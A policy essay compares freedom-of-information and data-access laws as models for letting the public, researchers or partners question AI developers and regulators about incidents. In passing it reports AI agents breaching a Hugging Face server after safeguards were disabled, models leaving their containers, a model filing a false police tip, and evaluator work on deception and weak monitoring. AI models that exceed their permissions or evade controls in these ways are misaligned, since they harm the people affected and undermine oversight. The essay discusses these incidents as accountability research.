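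The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to make records available to "any person", including companies and foreigners. Congress chose those words to replace a narrower rule in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which required agencies to open official records only to "persons properly and directly concerned" and let them decide who qualified. Critics complained that agencies used the phrase to turn people away, and Congress removed it in 1966. This is probably the clearest historical test of limiting who can request information.

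FOIA still treats some requesters differently. Intelligence agencies are not allowed to answer requests from foreign governments. People who want records for commercial use pay for an agency's search and review time, while journalists and academic researchers generally pay only for copies. An agency may therefore need to know a requester's purpose to set the fee, but it cannot use that purpose to decide whether they qualify. A right to ask about AI incidents could work the same way, giving a rival developer and a university researcher the same access but charging the rival more.

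### When authorities ask for reasons

The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's first case concerned Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state-owned atomic company, and involved a demand that a requester give reasons for wanting information. According to the Committee's *Доклад о работе седьмого совещания* (2005), the complaint came from Green Salvation, a Kazakh environmental group. The information requested included a feasibility study for a legal change that would have let Kazakhstan import and dispose of foreign radioactive waste.

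The Committee found that Article 4(1)(a) explicitly rules out requiring reasons for a request for information. UNECE adds that, on the Committee's findings, denying a group standing to challenge the response to its own request would breach the Convention. If a court could require an interest that the authority could not, requesters would face the same barrier when they challenged the response. The treaty's member states adopted a decision on Kazakhstan's compliance, published in UNECE's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties* (2005).

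Kazakhstan's environment ministry had by then produced a memo with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, confirming that people do not have to justify their requests. Officials used to asking for reasons are unlikely to stop just because a treaty has changed. According to the guide, the memo would be effective only if it were legally binding, reached officials and came with training.

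An authority can also discourage requests without asking for reasons. In a Slovak case, the Committee concluded that requiring a certified electronic signature on emailed requests would seriously limit access, and would breach Article 4 if Slovakia imposed it. In another case, it found that people do not have to cite the Convention or state that they are requesting environmental information, although it advises them to do both.

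Officials may still ask what a person wants. The Convention requires states to try to ensure that officials help the public find information, and Estonia's law requires officials to contact a requester promptly if the requester has not specified how they want to receive it. Asking which records someone needs can improve the answer, but asking why they need them gives an official grounds for treating them differently.

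### Arguments for the rule

One argument for the no-interest rule is that recipients can pass information on. If a regulator gives an incident report without conditions to a company harmed by the incident, the company can publish it immediately. A standing requirement would then control only who sees the report first.

The argument is sound for documents that an authority releases without conditions, but it has two limits. First, recipients can promise secrecy. METR and Redwood accepted redactions in return for access, and restricting who can ask does keep information private when access comes with such terms. Second, people who are free to share information often don't, and the public usually learns it only if someone makes the effort to tell them. A business that obtains a rival's inspection records for its own use, for example, has no reason to publish them.

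The rule's main drawback follows from the same argument. If release to one person is potentially release to the world, an official has to judge each request by the most dangerous person who might read the answer. An official who would willingly give the logs of a cyberattack to a university laboratory may have to withhold them from everyone, because the next request could come from a criminal. A no-interest rule therefore leaves the exemptions as the only way to protect secrets.

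Another argument is that officials cannot check motives. A developer that wanted a rival's test results could have a law firm or an employee's relative ask for them, so a purpose test would catch only people who answered honestly. Officials would also have to rank purposes, and would find it difficult to place a journalist who sells newspapers or a researcher who owns shares in an AI company.

This argument works against tests of purpose but is much weaker against tests of status, because officials can check whether somebody is a registered charity or works for a university. The Swedish rule failed because the number of members was a poor guide to which groups had something useful to contribute, not because members were hard to count. Any restriction on who can ask for AI information would therefore be better based on status than on purpose, but its supporters would have to justify the status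 they chose.

The argument for open rights that applies most directly to AI is that outsiders cannot show a stake in facts they do not know. A Hugging Face customer whose data the agent had accessed would have needed the logs to prove that the breach affected them, but a rule requiring that proof first would have denied them the logs. After a near miss, nobody outside the company could qualify under such a rule.

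A legislator can reduce this problem while still limiting who may ask. The Convention treats qualifying environmental organisations as having an interest, so they never have to show that a project affects them. A law on AI incidents could do the same for consumer groups or safety researchers. But somebody would have to keep a list of who qualifies, and the "online skeptics" whose questions Arnold and Llerena found useful would probably not be on it.

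Borrowing the Convention's own test would not help much either. For nuclear plants, the Committee has found that even a very small risk of an accident can make people part of the public concerned, and it considers how bad the accident would be and how far its effects could reach. AI developers in California must assess risks of events that could kill more than 50 people. Some of these events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, have no obvious geographical limit. If legislators applied the nuclear reasoning to them, nearly everyone would be part of the public concerned, and they would have to devise a stricter test if they wanted to exclude people.

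The final argument is one of principle. The treaty's preamble acknowledges that public authorities hold environmental information "in the public interest". On this view, an official who releases a document is returning it to the people for whom the state collected it, so it would be odd to ask why they want it. The argument applies easily to incident reports in a regulator's files, but less easily to a developer's logs, which the company created for its own purposes. Supporters of an open right to question developers therefore need another argument, such as that companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

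### Whether identity changes the answer

A law can prohibit officials from asking about a requester's interests and still let them see who the requester is. Brazil's freedom of information law requires requesters to give their real names and identification numbers, so researchers could test whether officials treat people differently when the law does not tell them to.

Michener, Velasco and colleagues (2020), in *Googling the requester*, sent freedom of information requests to nearly 700 of Brazil's largest municipalities. They used pairs of requesters, one "institutional", meaning linked to an organisation, and one "noninstitutional". Each request gave only an undistinctive name, an email address and an ID number, so an official would have had to look the requester up to find out which kind they were. They also varied the burden on officials, making some requests lower-burden and others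 moderate.

Institutional requesters received one-fifth more responses than noninstitutional ones. The gap widened when requests took more work to answer. On moderate-burden requests compared with lower-burden ones, noninstitutional requesters were 11% less likely than institutional ones to receive a compliant response. Michener and colleagues concluded that officials must have been searching for requesters' names online, a practice they call "identity-questing", and favouring people who seemed more important.

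The evidence for the unequal treatment is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Michener and colleagues inferred, without observing it, that officials searched for requesters' names, because they could find no other plausible explanation for the gap between requesters who looked alike on paper. The study also concerns local government in one country. A national AI regulator with a specialist information office might behave better, though there is no obvious reason why its staff would be less curious about who was asking. Requests about AI incidents would probably be laborious to answer, and the study found ordinary people at a greater disadvantage with laborious requests.

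The result suggests that letting people ask without showing an interest is not enough to ensure equal treatment if officials can see their names. Brazilian officials appear to have informally screened requesters by status, favouring people with institutions behind them. A law that admitted only accredited organisations would make that preference a rule.

A second reason to hide requesters' names is that people who fear reprisals may not ask at all, according to OECD OPSI's *Ensuring impartiality through identity neutrality provisions*. It describes intimidation and even violence against requesters as common around the world, particularly in emerging democracies. Digital Rights LAC's *Why Obliging Self-Identification is Wrong for Freedom of Information* imagines a milder case in which someone whose building gets dirty water sends a request to the local water authorities and the regulator,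 and officials google the person's name and find their Facebook profile. Only five of the 14 Latin American measures it counted, those of Brazil, Ecuador, Nicaragua, Panama and Peru, required a real name and an ID number, so a freedom of information law can be written without this requirement.

Article 3(8) of the Aarhus Convention requires states to ensure that nobody is penalised, persecuted or harassed for using their rights under it. The Convention's Compliance Committee has also applied this to harassment by private persons where the state failed to take the necessary measures to prevent it. In a Lithuanian case, the Committee found a breach after the State Security Department telephoned and visited people linked to a group that opposed a project. For AI, some of the developers' own employees and some of the businesses that depend on access to a developer's models will know exactly which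 questions to ask, but these groups might also have the most to fear from reprisals.

Michener and colleagues recommend that public bodies protect requesters' identities, either by default or when a requester asks. Protection by default seems preferable, because an official might treat the few people who ask for anonymity with suspicion. But an authority that does not know who is asking will find it harder to charge commercial users more or to notice when one person has sent many requests.

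### Who uses an open right

Some groups may use an open right of access more than others. In *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the American law professor Margaret Kwoka studied the request logs of several US federal agencies and found that businesses made most of the requests at some of them, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. Some of these businesses obtained records to resell them. She later found that many requests at other agencies, such as those handling immigration, came from individuals or their lawyers seeking the individual's own file. Journalists and watchdog groups, whom Congress had in mind when it passed the law, were a minority.

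A right to question AI developers or their regulators would probably attract similar requesters, with rival laboratories, insurers, investors and law firms among the most frequent. Whether their requests would crowd out everyone else's would depend on resources and fees. But this pattern alone is not a good argument for requiring requesters to show a personal or financial interest. An insurer that covers a hacked company can easily show an interest in the hack, and so can a law firm's client or a person who wants their own file. A reporter who suspects that several developers have had the same failure, but has no stake in any of them, cannot. Such a requirement would admit most of the frequent requesters Kwoka identified and exclude many of the people Congress wrote the law to serve.

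## Rights to ask that depend on who you are

Freedom of information laws mostly bind public authorities. Rights to see a private company's records are usually limited to people who meet certain conditions, and several of these rights already apply to AI developers or to businesses that use their models. South Africa's law is unusually broad, covering records that someone needs to exercise a right. The rights also differ in who decides whether a requester qualifies.

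| Who may ask | Who decides whether they qualify | Who must answer | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose data an organisation may hold (GDPR, Article 15) | The organisation at first, then a data protection authority or court | The organisation | Their own data, and the logic of automated decisions about them |
| A person subject to a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems (AI Act, Article 86) | The organisation that used the system, at first | The same organisation | An explanation of the system's role in the decision |
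| A vetted researcher (Digital Services Act, Article 40) | A national regulator | A very large online platform or search engine | Non-public data for research on systemic risks |
| A company building a product on a general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 53) | The developer at first, then the European Commission | The developer | Technical documentation |
| An appointed evaluator | The developer | The developer | Whatever access the two negotiate |
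| A citizen of the state (some US state laws) | The public body | The public body | Public records |

### People a system has affected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask an organisation whether it processes personal data about them. If it does, Article 15 requires it to provide a copy, along with details such as where the data came from and who has received it. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more months for complex requests. It can ask for proof of identity if it reasonably doubts who is asking, but it cannot demand a reason for the request. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of their records even if they wanted it for a malpractice claim.

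Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation whether it holds their personal data without first proving that an incident affected them. The organisation has to search its records and find out. After the Hugging Face breach, a customer in Europe who feared that OpenAI's agents had copied their data could ask OpenAI whether it held any, including in the agents' logs. That put the customer in a stronger position than the journalists and academics whose letters OpenAI could ignore. But the answer would cover only the customer's own data, not why the agents attacked or which safeguards OpenAI had switched off. If the agents had taken only machine credentials, no individual would have had any copied personal data to ask for.

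The right has been hard to use against AI companies even for personal data. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI would not correct the error and did not properly answer a request for the data it held on the person. Regulators can also be slow. In January 2019 noyb complained about Spotify's answers to access requests, and the Swedish authority did not fine the company until June 2023.

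When an organisation makes significant decisions about people by purely automated means, Article 15 also requires it to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found them a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty. Showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

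Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that argues this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The ruling would help someone whom a model had wrongly scored as a bad borrower. It would help little after an event like the July breach, because a model that breaks into a server has not made a decision about anyone in the GDPR's sense.

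Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions that organisations make using certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A person who considers that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand that the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could explain that it rejected everyone below a certain score, but it might not know why the model produced that score, and Article 86 does not let the applicant ask the developer. The right will probably have little practical effect before the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

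### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. The model filled in the form as if it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

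If only affected people could question Anthropic, the police would qualify because the model had sent them false information, and the victim's relatives might too. But for 81 days neither had any reason to ask. The police could have shown that the incident affected them only after Anthropic had told them about it.

A right open to everyone would have helped only a little. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September, so for most of that period it could not have answered anyone correctly. Restricting who could ask would have made a difference in the week or two between detection and notification. A journalist with an open right could have asked for every case in which an Anthropic model had submitted a form to an outside website, without having heard of the Philadelphia tip. Under an affected-person rule, the police could not have asked even that, because they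 would first have had to show that they were among the recipients. An earlier request like the journalist's might also have prompted the company to search its logs sooner.

The case supports a duty to notify more strongly than it supports any particular rule on who may ask. The GDPR combines such a duty with a right of access. Under Article 34, an organisation must tell people about a data breach that is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk, so that they know what to request. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, according to Associated Press, but no AI statute required it to tell the Philadelphia police. If only affected people may ask, and the developer has no duty to notify them, the developer has considerable control over who learns enough to ask.

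### Accredited researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most developed system for vetting people who want a company's data. The system covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it applies to an AI model only if the model is part of such a service, as Grok is on X. Article 40 lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children, and to assess what the companies do about them.

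A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the work. They must also show that they can keep the data secure and that their request is necessary for the study and proportionate, and they must commit to publishing the results free of charge. Approval covers one project, so a researcher must apply again to study something else.

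The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on applications. For many of the largest platforms, including those of Google, Meta, TikTok and X, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher elsewhere can apply through their own national regulator, which sends the Irish regulator an initial assessment. If the application succeeds, the deciding regulator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for the request to be changed if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and the regulator has another 15 days to respond.

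Applications opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. Under these rules the regulator has 80 working days to decide, so even the earliest applicants could have waited until late February 2026. If everyone used the time allowed, a platform would not have to start preparing data until almost five months after the application. A researcher who had applied under similar rules on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, would still have been waiting in early December.

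A lighter form of access has a longer record. Article 40(12) requires platforms to give researchers data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts and their view counts. Both academics and researchers at nonprofit groups can use this right without a regulator's prior approval. Companies have still obstructed it. In December 2025, after an investigation of nearly two years, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently and its procedures put unnecessary obstacles in their way. Six weeks earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data.

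These cases suggest that accrediting researchers does not by itself secure their access. X had a strong interest in refusing, and it could also cause delay by disputing whether a given researcher qualified. The fine also shows the advantage of setting eligibility in law, since the Commission could penalise X for refusing researchers who were legally entitled to access. Nobody could penalise an AI developer in this way for turning away a university laboratory.

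### Companies that build on a model

Businesses that build products on other companies' models, such as a tutoring app that runs on GPT or Claude, are called downstream providers in the AI Act. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give them documentation that lets them understand its capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. The documentation must cover, among other things, the tasks the model can perform, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats it accepts and information about its training data. Developers can still protect trade secrets, and those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless it poses systemic risk.

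The voluntary code of practice for these developers adds something close to a right to ask. Signatories agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Article 89(2) lets a downstream provider complain to the AI Office if a developer does not meet its obligations. The complaint must identify the developer's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the provider thinks the developer has broken them. It can also include information the provider has gathered itself.

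A business partner is well placed to ask useful questions, because an app company may notice that a model has started to ignore instructions before any journalist does, and it has a commercial reason to follow up. But the documents it has a right to see describe the product and need not include incident records. The company could argue that a tendency to break out of test environments is one of the "limitations" that Article 53 covers, though the developer could reply that the behaviour occurred in a different model. Article 53 would not have covered the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack, because no outside company was building on it.

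A partner also has reasons not to complain. It depends on the developer for the model, prices and often early access to new versions, and a formal complaint could damage the relationship. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether such complaints succeed. A business that only uses a finished chatbot, as many newspapers and hospitals do, is generally not a downstream provider and cannot use Article 89(2).

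### Evaluators chosen by the developer

The deepest outside access to AI developers comes from contracts. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

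Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes the announcement, describes the terms. The evaluators have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio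 and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR had previously worked under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

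METR published a second document that day, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

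OpenAI's version is narrower than the one Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scopes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors.

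Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms of the four. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Participating staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can see the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of past tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment apart from computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text.

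Under one of these terms, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This matters for incidents such as the July attack, which involved such a model. METR and Redwood could write about it because they had negotiated different terms. A group bound by Transluce's agreement could have told the Foundation's committee about that model but not the public. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

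Apollo can publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may use what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to talk to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships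 over time.

### Citizens and residents

Some freedom of information laws let only local people request records. Virginia's gives access to citizens of the state and to newspapers and broadcasters that reach it. Two people from other states challenged this restriction: Mark McBurney of Rhode Island, who wanted to know why a Virginia agency had delayed his child support claim, and Roger Hurlbert of California, who collected property records for clients. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It held that access to public records under such laws was not a fundamental privilege that states must extend to citizens of other states, and that Virginia's law did not unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Tennessee and Arkansas have similar restrictions.

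An American state could therefore probably give only its own residents the right to question its AI regulator, but the restriction would be easy to evade. MuckRock, a US organisation that helps people file records requests, uses local volunteers to submit them in states that reject requests from non-residents. Such a restriction keeps out only people who do not know about these volunteers or cannot wait for one.

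Since 2002, the federal Freedom of Information Act has barred foreign governments and their representatives from obtaining records from intelligence agencies, but not from other agencies. This could affect requests about AI incidents because the National Security Agency, one of the three federal agencies that accept voluntary reports, is an intelligence agency. A European regulator therefore could not file a request with the NSA, but could file one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not an intelligence agency. A private citizen of the same country could file with either, though each agency could still refuse on other grounds.

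### What gates buy

Selected evaluators have found problems that the public could not have found. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Using non-public material, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

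Access during development matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An evaluator needs to see the company at work to assess those risks.

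Confidentiality duties make this possible, and they apply only to people who can be identified and held to a promise. Small numbers also help, since about 15 interviews for METR were manageable but a company could not hold them for every interested blogger. These are good reasons to restrict access to raw transcripts, model weights and employees' time, but weaker reasons to restrict questions with short answers, such as when a company discovered an incident or how many similar ones it has had. Greg Casar's unanswered question about models leaving their containers was of this type, and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions in his first letter.

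### What gates cost

If only some people may query a developer, the fairness of the arrangement depends on who chooses them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules that bind accountants. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its published reviews, which counts against the suggestion that it is lenient. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to choose which criticisms to press, and outsiders cannot compare its work with that of groups the company never invited.

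Developers also decide which institutions to leave out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity did not rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic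 had withheld from a committee of an elected parliament evidence that an evaluator of its own choosing had seen.

White's admission points to a problem that better evaluators would not solve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so verdicts rest on judgment, and that safety standards cannot develop if the judgment is opaque. One trusted group can check whether a survey was miscounted, but experts disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a reader who cannot see the evidence has to choose whom to believe. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

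Social media research shows what can go wrong when only selected people have the data. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered that a dataset Facebook had given to approved academics left out about half of its US users. Teams had been working with it for some time. Giglietto found the error by comparing the restricted data with a public Facebook report.

Rules that grant access by status often exclude journalists. Most cannot become vetted researchers under the DSA because they do not belong to a research organisation. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many newsrooms had used to follow what was spreading on its platforms. Its replacement admitted academics and nonprofit researchers but excluded most commercial news organisations. Legislators can explicitly give journalists a right to ask, as Virginia's did for the press that serves the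 state, but they then have to define a journalist. A definition based on newspapers and broadcasters would miss many of the people who now investigate AI companies.

Speed matters more for incidents than for most research. A study of how a platform affects teenagers can wait five months for data, but a business deciding whether to replace its credentials after a breach needs an answer within days. A register of requesters approved in advance would remove most of that delay, but it would not help people who learn only after an incident that they have a reason to ask. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not know they had a reason until 7 October.

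## Whether the developer or the regulator must answer

A law that lets people ask about AI incidents must also specify who has to answer. The developer has the logs, and the regulator has what the developer reported to it. Environmental law offers limited guidance because the Aarhus Convention and freedom of information laws put the duty to answer on public authorities, and the leading AI developers are private companies.

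### When a company counts as a public authority

A private company can be a public authority under the Convention. Article 2(2), in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, covers government at every level and anyone "performing public administrative functions under national law". It also covers companies that either group controls and that provide public services relating to the environment.

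The EU's Court of Justice explained how far this extends in *Fish Legal* (C-279/12) in December 2013. Fish Legal, an anglers' organisation that takes legal action against polluters, had asked two privatised English water companies about discharges and clean-up operations, and Emily Shirley had asked a third about sewer capacity in a Kent village. The companies denied that the rules on environmental information applied to them.

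The Court set two tests. A company performs public administrative functions if the law entrusts it with a service in the public interest and gives it powers to provide that service that private parties do not normally have. A company is under public control if an authority has such decisive influence over the service that the company does not run it autonomously. In 2015 a British tribunal ruled that the water companies were public authorities under the first test, since they could, for example, buy land compulsorily and make byelaws. It found that they did not meet the second test, although the state regulates them closely.

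An AI developer would normally fail both tests. No statute entrusts OpenAI or Anthropic with a public service, and neither company can buy land compulsorily. A developer that sells a model to a ministry is only a supplier. The answer might differ for a state-owned laboratory, or for a private body that certifies high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

British freedom of information law has a similar limit. Ministers can bring a private organisation within the Freedom of Information Act if it exercises public functions or provides a service that an authority is responsible for, but not merely because its products are risky. In 2011 they brought in UCAS, which processes university applications, and the Financial Ombudsman Service.

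The Convention requires little of companies that are not public authorities. Under Article 5(6), states need only "encourage" operators with a significant effect on the environment to inform the public regularly, for example through voluntary eco-labels. However, Article 5(1)(b) requires states to set up mandatory systems that keep authorities informed about activities that could significantly affect the environment, and anyone can then ask the authorities for that information. California, New York and Illinois adopted only the reporting requirement, because they exempt AI developers' reports from their public records laws.

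A 2003 protocol to the Convention goes further by requiring states to publish registers of pollution. Hafen (2025), in a report for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, describes the EU's register, which covers about 60,000 industrial installations. Norway's register shows each plant's emissions beside its permit limit and includes full inspection reports. A register of AI incidents modelled on Norway's would name the developer and show what the regulator found, which an anonymised annual summary cannot do. Hafen complains that the EU version refers to confidential business information without specifying what that covers, and this complaint would apply to AI too.

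### Laws that let people question companies

Some legislators require companies to answer requests for information directly. Norway did this for environmental information and later created a similar right to information about human rights and working conditions.

| Law | Who may ask | Who must answer | Deadline | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Environmental Information Act (2003) | Anyone | Public and private undertakings whose activities or products may have more than an insignificant effect on the environment | One month, or two for large or complex requests | Request too general or clearly unreasonable; a genuine need for secrecy in the particular case, such as trade secrets |
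| Norway, Transparency Act (2021) | Anyone, in writing | Larger companies | Three weeks, or two months if answering is disproportionately burdensome | Request too vague or clearly unreasonable; personal matters; competitively sensitive business information |
| EU, REACH, Article 33(2) | Consumers | Suppliers of articles containing more than 0.1% by weight of a listed hazardous substance | 45 days | None listed, but the supplier need only give information available to it |
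| South Africa, Promotion of Access to Information Act, section 50 | Anyone who requires the record to exercise or protect a right | Private bodies | 30 days, extendable by 30 | Include privacy, trade secrets, confidences owed to others, safety and legal privilege, subject to a public interest override |

Norway's environmental law comes closest to an Aarhus right against companies. Net Zero Compare (2025), a guide to climate regulation, describes the duty on private undertakings to provide information and a formal appeal for people whom a company refuses or ignores. The Act also requires undertakings to know which aspects of their activities could have more than an insignificant effect on the environment. An AI law would need a similar duty, because a right to ask is useless until the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face breach for about a week, and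 Anthropic took more than two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Norway's Transparency Act covers how companies deal with harm to human rights and working conditions in their own operations and supply chains. *Evaluering av åpenhetsloven* (2025), an evaluation by the children and families ministry, Barne- og familiedepartementet, says the Act was expected to cover about 9,000 companies, including larger foreign companies that sell in Norway and are liable for tax there. Forbrukertilsynet (2023), the consumer authority that supervises the Act, told companies that they must answer questions in writing, adequately and understandably. Someone could therefore ask an AI developer covered by the Act how it treats the workers who label its training data. Questions about a model breaking out of a test would usually fall outside the Act, unless the incident harmed a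 fundamental right such as privacy.

Under the Act, a company that knows of actual harm to fundamental human rights must disclose it on request, even if it could otherwise refuse because the information is competitively sensitive. An AI law could include a similar rule, so that a developer could withhold details of a model's design but could not refuse to confirm an incident that it knew had harmed people.

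Borch and Schjøll (2024), in *Forbrukeres forhold til åpenhetsloven*, surveyed consumers for Barne- og familiedepartementet. Of the 4,615 people who were sent questionnaires, 1,719 replied, and only 9% of those had heard of the Act. The researchers also interviewed ten civil society organisations and got the impression that a few groups used the law very actively, knew one another and worked together. The ministry had expected journalists, academics and investors to find the law useful as well. A right to question AI developers might also have only a handful of regular users, but they could serve a wider public if they published the answers.

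KPMG's *Evaluering av virkningene av åpenhetsloven* (2024) draws partly on a survey of 600 companies, of which 273 replied. Companies that knew the law best may have been over-represented. Most found the Act clear and workable. Several complained about the number of questionnaires they received, but these came from customers and business partners making their own checks. Some also thought the duty to answer requests created privacy and security risks.

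Neither survey tested companies by sending them requests and counting the replies. Researchers have done this for REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which lets consumers ask whether a product contains a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer. Britain kept this right and its 45-day limit for replies after leaving the EU, according to the UK government's *Review of Article 33* (2023).

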